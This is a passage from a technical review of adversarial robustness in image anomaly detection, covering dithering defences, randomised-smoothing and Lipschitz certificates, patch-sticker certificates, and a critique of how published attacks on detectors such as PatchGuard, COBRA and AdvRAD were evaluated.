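Dithering followed by a blur beats strong diffusion in every column with a tiny fraction of the computation. But the blur alone provides most of the protection, and dithering adds only two points under PGD and seven under SIA.

The team also tested an attacker who knows about the dithering. Rounding has no useful gradient, so the attack passes the gradient through as if the rounding were not there. This lowered mIoU only from 64.6% to 63.2%, but the attack as they describe it leaves out the blur, an ordinary differentiable operation that any informed attacker would include. The gradient approximation also worked badly, because when the attack dithered the image at every step, the resulting images no longer fooled even an undefended classifier, which got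 91.6% of them right. The defence may therefore be weaker than it appears from these figures.

Larger transformers benefited more from dithering, the opposite of what Khan and Krawczyk found with their purifier. In an image retrieval task under SIA, dithering with three levels and no blur gave a mean average precision of 72.0% with the small DINOv2, 82.8% with the medium-sized one and 88.9% with the large one. Dithering has no weights to train, so this result lends some support to the view that the problem with larger models lies in the purifier rather than the transformer.

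Nobody appears to have tested dithering on an anomaly detector. Its effect would probably depend on the shape of the defect. A stain that darkens a whole 14 × 14 patch by 16 steps out of 255 removes 3,136 units of brightness per channel, so about 25 of the 196 pixels end up one level lower. A scratch one pixel wide that crosses the patch and is 40 steps darker changes only four or five pixels, which is hard to distinguish from the dithering itself, and the blur would weaken the scratch's effect further. A detector with a memory bank would be easy to adapt, because dithering its normal reference images too would make the dots count as normal.

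## What can be guaranteed mathematically

All the robustness figures so far show how far a particular attack lowered a detector's performance. A stronger attack may lower it further, as AutoAttack did with AdvRAD. A certificate is a proof that no input change within a stated budget can alter a given output. The true robustness therefore lies between the lower bound from a certificate and the upper bound from an attack.

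A certificate guarantees that a detector's output will stay the same under the perturbations it covers, not that the output is correct. If the detector misclassifies a scratched screw as normal, a certificate for that output guarantees only that those perturbations won't change it.

Exact methods can determine whether a harmful change exists, but only for small networks. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reports that none had worked on networks with more than about 100,000 activations. A single layer of the small vision transformer outputs 256 × 384 = 98,304 numbers, which is almost that many. Certificates for large networks come from conservative methods. These either prove that no harmful change exists or give no answer, which can happen even when the output is safe.

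### Voting under random noise

Randomised smoothing is the main method that works on networks of any size. For a detector with anomaly score S and threshold h, it has five steps:

1. Make many copies of the image and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value of each copy.
2. Score each copy and record "anomalous" if the score exceeds h and "normal" otherwise.
3. Take the majority verdict as the output. The detector, the noise and the vote together form a new detector, called the smoothed detector.
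4. From the votes, compute a lower confidence bound p on the share of all possible noisy copies that would give this verdict.
5. If p is above 50%, the majority verdict is the same for every changed image within the Euclidean radius

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a share p of a standard normal distribution lies.

The proof rests on a worst case. Changing the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. Cohen and colleagues asked which detector would lose the most votes from this move, among all those that give the verdict on a share p of the original cloud. The answer is a detector whose boundary is a flat plane at right angles to δ. Its share of votes falls to

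$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

If p is 0.99 and the change is as long as σ, 91% of the votes remain. The share stays above one half as long as the change is shorter than R. The proof does not depend on how the detector works, so it holds for a vision transformer and for a memory bank, whose nearest-neighbour distance makes gradient attacks difficult.

The bound in step 4 limits the radius, because a finite number of votes cannot prove that p is 1. If all n copies give the same verdict and the evaluator accepts a 0.1% risk of error, the lower bound on p is 0.001^(1/n), because for any smaller p the probability of n votes for that verdict would be less than 0.1%. The table shows the best possible result for σ = 0.25.

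| Noisy copies, all with the same verdict | Lower bound p | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.993 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 0.95 |

Using a thousand times as many copies makes the radius only two and a half times as large. A bound of 0.99 requires at least 688 copies and gives a radius of 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58.

A change of length 0.58, spread evenly over all the colour values of a 224 × 224 image, alters each value by only 0.38/255. The usual budget of 8/255 per value permits changes up to 21 times as long. To cover them all with p = 0.99, σ would have to be about 5.2, or roughly five times the range from black to white.

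Certified accuracy drops even at modest radii. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of classifications as correct at a radius of 0.5, with a smoothed classifier that was 67% accurate without an attack. At a radius of 3, they certified 12%, with a smoothed classifier that was 44% accurate without an attack.

### A certified anomaly score

Cao and colleagues applied smoothing to AdvRAD, which uses a diffusion model's reconstruction error as its anomaly score. Each image's certified radius depends on the detection threshold, so they summarise the results across thresholds as a certified AUC. At each threshold, a defective image counts as detected only if the smoothed detector flags it with a certified radius at least as large as the attack budget. A normal image counts as a false alarm unless the detector passes it with a certified radius at least that large. The area under the resulting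 curve is a lower bound on the AUROC under any attack within the budget.

The theorem in the paper is flawed because its condition concerns the share of noisy copies that score above h, but its conclusion concerns their average score. Suppose the threshold h is 5. If 99% of the copies score 5.01 and the rest score 0, the average is 4.96, which is below the threshold even though almost every copy is classified as anomalous. Using the median instead of the average would repair the argument, because the median exceeds h whenever most of the copies do.

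The certified AUCs below are percentages for four categories of MVTec AD. The radius is the attack's Euclidean budget, so 0 means no attack.

| Category | σ = 0.125, radius 0 | σ = 0.125, radius 0.1 | σ = 0.25, radius 0 | σ = 0.25, radius 0.1 | σ = 0.25, radius 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 99.9 | 92.0 | 66.5 | 28.8 | 12.4 |
| Grid | 100 | 99.9 | 99.6 | 98.2 | 98.2 |
| Toothbrush | 100 | 97.2 | 100 | 98.1 | 91.7 |
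| Wood | 98.3 | 84.8 | 96.0 | 79.2 | 66.7 |

At σ = 0.125, the certified AUC at a radius of 0.2 is 0% in all four categories. The number of noisy copies probably explains this more than any weakness in the detector. With 100 copies and a 0.1% risk of error, even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of only 1.5σ, or 0.19, so no image could reach 0.2. More copies might raise some of these scores from zero to high values.

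Stronger noise extends the certified radius but can hide the defect, which Cao and colleagues call a major limitation. A σ of 0.25 is a standard deviation of about 64 on the 0–255 pixel scale. Detection holds up at this noise level for toothbrushes and grids, but for bottles the AUC drops from 99.9% to 66.5% even without an attack.

These guarantees cover only very small changes. AdvRAD works on images of 256 × 256 pixels, so a change of length 0.2, spread evenly, shifts each colour value by 0.12/255. The budget of 2/255 in AdvRAD's main tests allows changes up to 17 times as long. All four categories are also among those where AdvRAD resists attacks best.

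AutoAttack with a Euclidean budget of 0.2 lowered AdvRAD's AUROC on toothbrushes to 84.2%, below the certified 91.7%. The two results are consistent because the attack was on the ordinary detector and the certificate covers the smoothed one. A factory that wanted the guarantee would have to run the smoothed detector, with all its noisy copies of the image, on every product. The certificate also covers only the image score, not AdvRAD's error map.

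### Defects inside the certified ball

In ordinary classification, a larger certified radius is always welcome, because a photograph of a cat is a long way from any photograph of a dog. A defective image can be very close to a normal one. If a blemish covers k pixels and changes all three colour values of each by c, on a scale from 0 to 1, its Euclidean length is

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2=c\sqrt{3k}$$

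A blemish of 5 pixels with a contrast of 0.1, about 26 steps out of 255, has a length of 0.39. A ball of radius 0.58 around a normal image therefore contains the same image with the blemish added. If the certificate guarantees that the smoothed detector classifies every image in the ball as "normal", it also proves that the detector misses this defect.

The problem affects only small or faint defects. At a contrast of 0.1, blemishes of up to 11 pixels fit inside the ball. A stain of the same contrast that fills one 14 × 14 image patch has a length of 2.4 and lies far outside the ball.

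A better certification method cannot avoid this limit, because it follows only from the distance between a normal image and its blemished copy. If the two images have certified radii R₁ and R₂, the balls of those radii around them cannot overlap, since an image in both would need two different verdicts. The radii can therefore add up to no more than the distance between the images, which is 0.39. Even AdvRAD's budget of 0.2 is slightly too large for both images to be certified, because the radii would add up to 0.4.

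A limit on the change to each colour value would suit inspection better, because a limit of 8 steps excludes the blemish, which changes each value by 26. But Gaussian noise gives a guarantee for a Euclidean ball, and Cohen and colleagues proved that p alone is not enough to guarantee any larger region that contains this ball.

Higher resolution helps somewhat. If the image is 1,024 pixels wide instead of 224, the same blemish covers about 100 pixels and has a length of 1.8. Cohen and colleagues also point out that larger images remain recognisable under stronger noise. Many of the detectors tested for robustness shrink their images, which removes this advantage.

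### From one score to a whole map

A certified map needs a proof for each pixel or patch. Using the smallest per-pixel radius for the whole map fails as soon as one pixel, perhaps on the edge of a defect, gets an even split of votes, because the smallest radius is then zero.

*Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021) solved this problem for semantic segmentation with SegCertify. The method fixes a required share of votes τ in advance, so every certified pixel has the same radius, σΦ⁻¹(τ). It abstains on a pixel if it cannot establish with enough confidence that the most common class's share exceeds τ. With σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75, the radius is 0.17.

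Testing many pixels at once also requires a correction. A 224 × 224 map has 50,176 pixels, so a 0.1% risk of error on each could produce about 50 false certificates. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted risk by the number of pixels. To show that a pixel's share exceeds 0.75, an evaluator needs 25 unanimous votes without the correction and 62 with it. SegCertify can use a slightly less strict version, which sorts the pixels by the strength of their evidence and relaxes the requirement after each success. A transformer that scores 256 image patches has fewer outputs to test, so 44 unanimous votes would be enough for each.

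The share of abstentions grows with the noise. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) lists abstention rates for street scenes. SegCertify abstains on 7% of pixels at a radius of 0.17 with σ = 0.25, and on 39% at a radius of 0.82 with σ = 0.5. The method from *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024) lowers these shares to 5% and 28% by falling back on a broader class, such as "vehicle" instead of "car", when the votes are split. An anomaly map has only two classes, so it has no useful broader class to fall back on.

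Even a small share of abstentions could make an anomaly map useless. Only 2.7% of the pixels in MVTec AD are defective, so a method could certify 97% of all pixels and still abstain on every defect. Abstentions are most likely near defect boundaries, where a little noise can change the prediction, and most of a small defect lies near its boundary. In a defect of 3 × 3 image patches, for example, eight of the nine patches are on the edge. Papers should therefore report certification rates separately for normal and defective pixels.

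*Towards Better Certified Segmentation via Diffusion Models* (2023) refines SegCertify with a diffusion model that removes the noise from each copy before segmentation. This significantly improves the certified results on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, and on PASCAL-Context. In anomaly detection, such a model might remove the defect along with the noise, as DiffPure does.

The other refinement, *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (Schuchardt et al., 2022), varies the noise across the image. To certify the output for one grid cell, it can use weak noise near that cell and strong noise further away. A linear program then combines the guarantees for all outputs, given that an attacker has one budget for the whole image. This could suit defects, because a scratch would stay visible while strong noise covered the rest of the picture. But the benefit depends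 on each output relying mainly on its surroundings, and the wide attention that PatchGuard encourages makes that less likely. The method is also slow, taking 1,204 seconds and 153,600 noisy copies for one street scene.

### The closest result for a transformer's map

No published certificate appears to cover a transformer's anomaly map. The closest result concerns attribution maps, which show how much each pixel contributed to a classifier's decision. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz et al., 2025) marks the highest K% of values in such a map as important and the rest as unimportant, then applies SegCertify to the resulting two-class segmentation. With 100 noisy copies, σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75, each certified pixel has a radius of 0.10.

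Anani and colleagues tested ten ways of computing attribution maps on ViT-B/16, a medium-sized vision transformer, and twelve on convolutional networks. One of these, RISE, hides random parts of the image and records how the classifier's output changes. On the transformer, it gave the best balance between the share of pixels certified and how well those pixels fell on the right object. Maps from the last layer were generally more robust than maps computed at the level of individual pixels. This is mildly encouraging for anomaly maps, which are also coarse grids computed from deep features.

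An anomaly map would need a fixed threshold instead of a fixed percentage, since marking the highest 5% of scores would flag a defect in every normal image. The threshold could be 0.5 for PatchGuard, which outputs probabilities. A memory bank has no natural threshold, but smoothing can certify a range of scores instead of a verdict. With σ = 0.25 and a budget of 0.2, an attack cannot move a patch's median score outside the 21st to 79th percentiles of its scores on noisy copies of the original image. Using the lower end of this range for defective patches and the upper end for normal ones would give a certified pixel AUROC.

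Speed need not be a serious obstacle. At the speed of AnomalyDINO with its purifier, 100 noisy copies would take about a second, plus the time for the statistics. It is less clear whether a frozen DINOv2 can still separate a scratch from clean metal under noise of 38 or 64 steps. The detector may need training on noisy images, which might reduce its performance on clean ones.

### Networks with a built-in limit

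Smoothing requires many passes through the network because it treats the network as a black box. A network whose output can never change faster than its input needs only one. Such a network is called 1-Lipschitz, and its score f satisfies

$$|f(x+\delta)-f(x)|\le\lVert\delta\rVert_2$$

for every image x and every change δ.

*Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Béthune, Novello and colleagues, 2023) builds a one-class detector on this principle. The detector's score estimates the distance from an image to the boundary of the set of normal images, positive inside the set and negative outside. Unlike with an anomaly score, a high score therefore indicates a normal image. The whole network is 1-Lipschitz because its layers preserve the length of their input and its activation function only sorts values.

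Certified AUROC for a budget ε is then the ordinary AUROC calculated after subtracting ε from the score of every normal image and adding ε to the score of every anomalous one. If a normal image scores 0.5 and a defective one scores −0.1, a budget of 0.2 moves them to 0.3 and 0.1, which are still in the right order. At a budget of 0.3, they tie at 0.2. The guarantee is certain rather than very probable because it involves no noise or confidence bound.

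Training needs examples from outside the normal set, and Béthune and colleagues generate them without designing any defects. They begin with images of pure random noise and move each one a random part of the way towards the network's current boundary, in at most about 16 steps along the gradient. The network trains to separate these images from normal ones, which improves the boundary, and the process repeats. The loss for an image with label y, +1 for normal and −1 for generated, is

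$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda\max\big(0,\,m-y f(x)\big)-y f(x)$$

The first term penalises images that lie within a margin m of the boundary or on the wrong side of it, and the last term pushes the two groups of scores as far apart as the Lipschitz limit allows. Béthune and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, the result matches the true distance up to the constant m.

The method is competitive with other one-class detectors on tabular and image data, but small defects would be very hard for it to detect. An image with a blemish of length 0.39 is at most 0.39 away from a normal image, so even a perfect distance function would score it no lower than −0.39. To detect the blemish, the network would have to place the boundary that precisely around every normal variation in position, lighting and texture. Béthune and colleagues use neither a transformer nor an anomaly map.

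Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, extended the principle to whole maps. If the network's outputs together change by at most L times the length of the input change, a correctly labelled pixel has a certified radius of

$$R_\omega=\frac{M_\omega}{\sqrt2\,L}$$

where M_ω is the gap between its highest and second-highest class scores. The attacker has to pay for all the pixels from one budget, and the costs add up as squares:

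$$\sum_{\omega\ \text{changed}}R_\omega^2\le\varepsilon^2$$

If every pixel has a radius of 0.1, an attack of length 0.3 can change the predictions for at most nine pixels, since 9 × 0.01 = 0.09. Judging each pixel separately would guarantee none of the predictions, because 0.3 exceeds every radius. Massena and colleagues find the worst case for a whole image by sorting the pixels by radius and adding up the squared radii, smallest first, until the total reaches the squared length of the attack.

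This method was compared with SegCertify on 1,024 × 1,024 street scenes, with abstentions counted as errors. The smoothed networks were ordinary networks trained on noisy images.

| Euclidean budget | Method | Certified pixel accuracy | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Lipschitz network | 81.8% | 0.1 s |
| 0.1 | SegCertify, 60 copies | 53.5% | 60 s |
| 0.1 | SegCertify, 80 copies | 83.1% | 62 s |
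| 0.17 | Lipschitz network | 77.3% | 0.1 s |
| 0.17 | SegCertify, 60 copies | 38.9% | 60 s |
| 0.17 | SegCertify, 120 copies | 84.8% | 63 s |

The Lipschitz network is about 600 times faster than SegCertify and nearly as accurate at the smaller budget, but SegCertify with enough copies is clearly better at the larger one. Doubling the copies from 60 to 120 adds only about three seconds, so much of SegCertify's time must go into work other than running the network. The statistical tests for about a million pixels are a likely cause, and an anomaly map with a few hundred patches would need far fewer tests.

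Massena and colleagues also certified a network that outlines polyps in bowel images. This task is much closer to anomaly localisation, though the network was trained on labelled polyps. An attacker with a budget of 0.1 could hide at most 61.2% of the polyp pixels, which leaves 38.8% guaranteed. With a budget of 0.3, only 12.9% are guaranteed. The true worst case may be less severe, because the calculation allows any combination of output changes within the limit, including some that no input could produce.

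The network is convolutional. Massena and colleagues left out transformers because standard attention has no global Lipschitz bound. The bound by Yudin and colleagues is not enough on its own to certify a transformer, since a certificate would need a bound that holds everywhere in the ball around an input.

### Guarantees against random changes

Hashemi and colleagues report that their method leaves 0.06% to 0.08% of pixels uncertified, compared with 7% to 39% for SegCertify on the same street scenes and at the same radii. Their method takes 210 seconds per image. It draws 921 random changes within the budget, records how far the network's outputs move, and uses nearly the largest movement to set a range for each output. It certifies a pixel if the range for its class lies entirely above the ranges for all other classes.

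This is a different kind of guarantee. With 99.7% confidence, at least 99% of changes drawn uniformly at random will leave the certified pixels as they are. An attacker does not draw changes at random, and 921 random draws would almost certainly miss the harmful ones that PGD finds. Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge the assumption of random changes and leave an extension to worst-case distributions for future work. For an anomaly detector, the method could give useful assurance about sensor noise, but not about deliberate attacks. They tested it on convolutional segmentation networks, not on anomaly maps.

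### Certificates against stickers

An adversarial patch can completely change the pixels it covers, so a Euclidean radius doesn't help. Certified defences instead limit how many parts of the computation the patch can reach. The 2021 classifier defence that shares PatchGuard's name, *PatchGuard: A Provably Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches via Small Receptive Fields and Masking*, uses a convolutional network in which each feature depends on a small square of the image. If these squares are 17 pixels wide and start 8 pixels apart, a patch 32 pixels wide can touch at most 6 × 6 = 36 of the 676 features in a 224 × 224 image. The defence masks features that seem corrupted before combining the rest.

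Masking could be harmful in anomaly detection, because a real defect produces a few features with unusually strong evidence. An anomaly map doesn't need masking if each patch score depends only on a small square of the image. A sticker outside that square cannot change the score, so it cannot hide a defect elsewhere on the product. However, the scores then lack the context needed to detect some defects. In a standard vision transformer, every token can depend on the whole image, so this guarantee does not hold.

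*Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (Salman et al., 2021) provides a guarantee against adversarial patches by showing the transformer only part of the image at a time. The transformer classifies many versions of the image, each reduced to a narrow vertical band, and the majority vote decides the class. With 224 bands, each 19 pixels wide, a sticker 32 pixels wide touches at most 50 bands, so it cannot change a two-class verdict that has at least 163 votes. Transformers suit this scheme because they can drop the tokens outside the band, which also saves time. The method is two to five times slower than an ordinary ResNet, and earlier smoothing methods were up to a hundred times slower than this one.

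Salman and colleagues classify whole images, and their majority vote would not work for small defects. A scratch 20 pixels wide appears in only 38 of the 224 bands, so most of the votes would be "normal" even without an attack. A detector could instead flag the product if any band looks anomalous. A sticker far enough from the scratch could not then prevent the alarm, though it could easily cause one. Defects visible only in context, such as a misplaced component, might go unnoticed in every band.

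*Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues, 2022) proposes demasked smoothing for complete maps. The method masks different parts of the image in turn, fills each gap with an image-completion model, and segments every completed image. The recovery version gives each pixel the majority label, which is safe if the sticker can affect too few of the completed images to overturn it. The detection version is guaranteed only to reveal an attack. It arranges the masks so that at least one covers the sticker completely, wherever it is, and checks whether all the segmentations agree.

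On ADE20K, a large collection of everyday scenes, demasked smoothing certified 46% of pixels for recovery against a sticker covering 0.5% of the image, and 63% for detection against one covering 1%. It works with any segmentation model and needs no retraining, so a transformer that produces anomaly maps could use it directly, but nobody appears to have tried this. The weak point would be the image-completion step, because a model completing a scratched surface will probably fill the gap with clean metal. Predictions on the completed images would then differ at the scratch even without an attack. For recovery, the majority vote might still preserve the defect if most masks left it visible. For detection, the scratch itself would trigger the alarm, which would at least stop the faulty part.

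## What the published tests establish

No certificate covers a transformer's anomaly map, so all the evidence for robust localisation comes from attacks. Robust AUROC is a claim about the worst change within the budget. For a random normal image x and a random defective image z, it is

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_\varepsilon=\Pr\Big[\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}S(z+\delta)>\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}S(x+\delta)\Big]$$

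Apart from sampling error, the AUROC measured under any one attack can be too high but never too low.

An attacker may leave an image unchanged, so robust AUROC cannot exceed clean AUROC. An evaluator can combine attacks by keeping each normal image's highest score and each defective image's lowest. Suppose a normal image scores 0.5 and two defective images score 0.9. One attack lowers only the first defective image's score to 0.4, and another lowers only the second's to 0.4. Each attack alone gives an AUROC of 50%, and combining them gives 0%.

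All the patches of an image share one adversarial perturbation, so an evaluator scoring anomaly maps has to choose one attacked version of the whole image and cannot take each patch's worst score from a different attack.

### Three checks on an attack

*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) traces to Madry and colleagues the habit of reporting accuracy under PGD with a fixed number of steps, and warns that these figures depend heavily on the attack's settings. One danger is gradient masking, in which a defence hides the useful gradient from the attacker without removing the weakness. PGD then fails, but an attack that finds its direction another way may succeed.

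Carlini and colleagues published a checklist for such tests in 2019. As *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises it, evaluators should adapt their attacks to the defence, use several different kinds, and verify that each has converged. For anomaly detectors, this leads to three simple checks:

- An attack must not improve the detector's results.
- More steps or a larger budget must do at least as much damage.
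- An attack that takes the defence into account must do at least as much damage as one that ignores it.

If a result fails one of these checks by more than chance would explain, the attack did not find the worst case. The detector may still be robust, but the published figure is weaker evidence that it is.

### PatchGuard under other attacks

Nafez and colleagues tested PatchGuard with five attacks besides PGD-1000. The five include Composite Adversarial Attacks (CAA), which searches for a good sequence of simpler attacks, and Adaptive AutoAttack (A³), a later variant of AutoAttack that chooses its own starting directions. The table gives AUROC in per cent.

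| Dataset and task | PGD-1000 | CAA | AutoAttack | A³ | SegPGD | SEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec AD, detection | 71.1 | 74.8 | 70.8 | 69.8 | 71.9 | 69.2 |
| MVTec AD, localisation | 73.8 | 76.7 | 72.9 | 70.0 | 74.6 | 71.3 |
| VisA, detection | 74.3 | 78.5 | 74.6 | 73.1 | 75.0 | 73.6 |
| VisA, localisation | 85.2 | 87.4 | 85.5 | 84.7 | 85.0 | 83.7 |
| BTAD, detection | 82.1 | 83.4 | 82.0 | 80.7 | 81.9 | 80.8 |
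| BTAD, localisation | 73.0 | 74.7 | 72.3 | 71.5 | 72.9 | 71.1 |
| BraTS2021, detection | 81.0 | 84.7 | 81.9 | 80.3 | 82.0 | 81.1 |
| BraTS2021, localisation | 94.5 | 95.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 94.8 | 93.4 |

PatchGuard's localisation on MVTec AD stays between 70.0% and 74.6% under AutoAttack, A³, SegPGD and SEA. The most damaging attack in every row is A³ or SEA, but the result is only 0.7 to 3.8 points lower than under PGD-1000. This is good evidence that PatchGuard's robustness does not depend on one badly chosen attack. AdvRAD, the diffusion detector, scored far lower under AutoAttack than under PGD.

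AutoAttack is weaker than PGD-1000 in three of the eight rows, which is odd because the adapted version contains a PGD attack. Mirzaei and colleagues adapted AutoAttack in the same way for COBRA, and it was weaker than PGD-1000 on five of six datasets, including MVTec AD (77.0% under AutoAttack against 75.1% under PGD-1000).

A likely reason is that AutoAttack was built to measure accuracy. In its standard form, it stops attacking an image once the classifier mislabels it, and one of its components, FAB, looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. AUROC also depends on how far the score moves past the threshold, so an attack that stops there lowers AUROC less than it could. Withstanding AutoAttack is therefore weaker evidence of robustness for an anomaly detector than for a classifier.

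Nafez and colleagues also list black-box attacks and FGSM (single-step PGD) among their tests, but they give no results for either. Black-box results would be useful because gradient masking does not hinder an attack that needs no gradient. Mirzaei and colleagues do report one for COBRA. Its detection score on MVTec AD is 83.4% under the black-box attack and 75.1% under PGD-1000, a gap that is expected if the gradients are informative.

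### When an attack improves detection

Some results fail the first check. In the table below, detection AUROC (in per cent) is higher under attack than on clean images. For digit 1 in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, images of "1" are normal and all others are anomalies.

| Detector | Category | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard | MVTec AD, capsule | 71.8 | 79.6 |
| PatchGuard | MVTec AD, screw | 55.4 | 56.6 |
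| PatchGuard | BTAD, product 02 | 65.3 | 65.6 |
| COBRA | MVTec AD, carpet | 60.7 | 84.9 |
| COBRA | MNIST, digit 1 | 39.9 | 99.3 |

The differences for screws and BTAD's product 02 are small enough to come from chance, but those for capsules, carpet and the digit 1 are not. Capping each category's score under attack at its score without attack would lower PatchGuard's average robust detection on MVTec AD only from 71.1% to 70.5%, and COBRA's from 75.1% to 73.5%. The larger worry is that the same attack may also have been too weak in categories where the AUROC did go down.

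An attack on the map could produce this effect in PatchGuard, because it raises the scores of normal patches in a defective image, and PatchGuard's image score is the mean of the five highest patch scores. Suppose a normal capsule has one patch that wrongly scores 0.9 and the rest score 0.05, so its image score is 0.22. If a defective capsule has a missed defect surrounded by five patches that score 0.2, its image score is 0.20, and the detector wrongly ranks it below the normal capsule.

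The annotators marked the five surrounding patches as normal, so the attack raises their scores. If it adds 2 to the logit of every normal patch in both images, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.985, 0.05 becomes 0.28 and 0.2 becomes 0.65. The normal capsule now scores 0.42 and the defective one 0.65, so the two are ranked correctly. An attacker who wanted to ship the faulty capsule would have lowered the scores of those five patches instead.

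COBRA has no anomaly map, so its results need another explanation. It scores an image by its nearest normal example, as memory-bank methods do, so PGD may run into the same abrupt gradient changes. That is only a guess, and it is hard to see how those changes could account for a jump of 59 points.

It is not entirely clear which attack produced PatchGuard's detection figures. The main text defines a separate attack on the image score, whereas the supplement by Nafez and colleagues describes attacks on the sum of the losses over all patches. The supplement also describes raising the loss in normal regions and lowering it in anomalous ones. Lowering the loss on a defect would help the detector find it, so "loss" here presumably refers to the anomaly score.

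Nafez and colleagues tabulate no result for an attack aimed only at detection. They attribute PatchGuard's resistance to such an attack to training against attacks that flip every patch, which they consider harder. This training teaches the model to keep a defect's score high under attack, but always while the attack also raises scores in the rest of the image. The missing result matters because an attacker who only wants to hide the defect can use the whole perturbation budget to lower scores.

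### More steps and larger budgets

Nafez and colleagues tested PatchGuard at three attack budgets but trained a new model for each, so the results do not show how one model responds to stronger attacks. In seven of the eight series, robustness falls as the budget rises. The exception is localisation on VisA, where the score is 88.7% at 2/255, 77.5% at 4/255 and 85.2% at 8/255.

Separate training could explain the dip, but then the model trained at 8/255 would have to resist small attacks much better than the model trained for them. The figure could also be a misprint, since 87.5% would fit between the neighbouring values.

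COBRA's test is more useful because it attacks one model at budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. Detection on MVTec AD falls at every step, from 81.6% to 34.2%. On VisA, detection is still 73.8% at 2/255 but drops to 52.9% at 4/255 and 30.7% at 8/255, so the small loss at 2/255 is a poor guide to the loss at slightly larger budgets.

The frozen-DINOv2 defence, which combines PatchShift and FeaturePurifier, also degrades steadily. Khan and Krawczyk attacked it at up to 16/255, where detection fell to 67.0% on MVTec AD and 54.3% on VisA. They take the absence of a sudden collapse as a sign of real robustness. This is mild evidence at best, because an attack hampered by masking can also improve slowly as its budget grows. On MVTec AD, the adaptive attack lowers detection to almost the same level (67.1%) at 8/255, so knowing about the defence helps the attacker about as much as doubling the budget.

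A sweep of perturbation budgets should continue until it reaches one at which any detector must fail. With a budget of 128/255, an attacker can turn every image the same mid-grey, so no detector can have a robust AUROC above 50%. A higher measured figure at that budget means the attack is flawed. None of the three teams tested a budget this large.

PatchGuard's Euclidean tests give another reason to doubt its reported robustness at the main budget of 8/255. A Euclidean budget of 128/255 lowers detection on MVTec AD from 88.1% to 77.2% and localisation from 92.7% to 78.3%. The main budget allows a change about 24 times as large in Euclidean length, but lowers detection by only another 6.1 points and localisation by another 4.5. This may be partly because a Euclidean attack can concentrate on the few places that matter most. PGD may also be getting stuck before it finds the strongest attack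 at the larger budget, in which case the true robustness there is lower than reported.

These Euclidean budgets seem to come from work on much smaller images. *Auto-ART* (2026), a system for automated robustness testing, uses Euclidean budgets from 0.1 to 2.0 on CIFAR-10 images of 32 × 32 pixels. The 224 × 224 images PatchGuard uses have 49 times as many colour values, so the largest possible Euclidean change is seven times as large. A budget of 0.5 on a CIFAR-10 image therefore corresponds to 3.5 on a PatchGuard image.

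### Gradient masking in the frozen-DINOv2 defence

Khan and Krawczyk conclude that their adaptive attack rules out gradient masking. Their results do not support a claim that strong, because the adaptive attack is weaker than the blind one in three of six comparisons. Two of those differences are under a point, but the third is unlikely to be due to chance. PRO on VisA is 79.1% under the adaptive attack and 72.1% under the blind one, and the blind result varies by only 1.2 points between runs.

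The paper reports that the adaptive attack is slightly weaker on VisA. It attributes the attack's greater strength elsewhere to the attacker's better information, which does not explain the VisA result. The attack's approximate gradients may have limited it. The attack also relies on the DistanceProbe, which learned to predict distances from tokens that had not passed through the purifier.

On MPDD, FGSM lowers PRO to 57.3%, while 20 steps of PGD lower it only to 59.2%. This contradicts the paper's statement that FGSM is the weakest attack in all settings, which the paper also uses as evidence against gradient masking. The 1.9-point difference could well be chance, since PRO on MPDD varies by 6.4 points between runs. But gradient masking remains possible, and the defence's true robustness may be lower than even its adaptive results suggest.

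### Comparing figures across papers

All three teams have released code, but Khan and Krawczyk's appears to be the only published re-run of PatchGuard. No critique of these tests seems to have appeared in 2026. The next table compares the AUROC (%) of the re-run and the original. The original used PGD-1000 and the re-run used PGD-20, both at 8/255.

| Dataset and task | Original, clean | Original, attacked | Re-run, clean | Re-run, attacked |
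|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec AD, detection | 88.1 | 71.1 | 92.7 | 68.3 |
| MVTec AD, localisation | 92.7 | 73.8 | 96.5 | 75.5 |
| VisA, detection | 88.5 | 74.3 | 90.8 | 75.8 |
| VisA, localisation | 96.9 | 85.2 | 97.2 | 85.1 |
| MPDD, detection | 85.4 | 68.6 | 85.8 | 70.6 |
| MPDD, localisation | 93.8 | 86.6 | 94.0 | 83.7 |

The results under attack agree to within three points throughout. This is reassuring, because a separate team with a rival method had little reason to overstate PatchGuard's performance. However, both teams may have used the same attack code, so the agreement does not show that the attack was strong.

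On MVTec AD, Khan and Krawczyk's re-run reports clean detection of 92.7%, which is 4.6 points higher than the original, yet its 20-step attack does more damage than the original's 1,000-step attack. They do not explain the higher clean figure. The choice of attack cannot affect results on clean images, so the two teams probably tested different trained models. The 92.7% is also identical to the original figure for clean localisation, which might be a coincidence or a copying error.

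They write that they re-ran all the competing methods under PGD-20. Yet their four figures for COBRA, clean and attacked on MVTec AD and VisA, exactly match those that Mirzaei and colleagues published using PGD-1000. They much more likely took these figures from the COBRA paper than re-ran the method.

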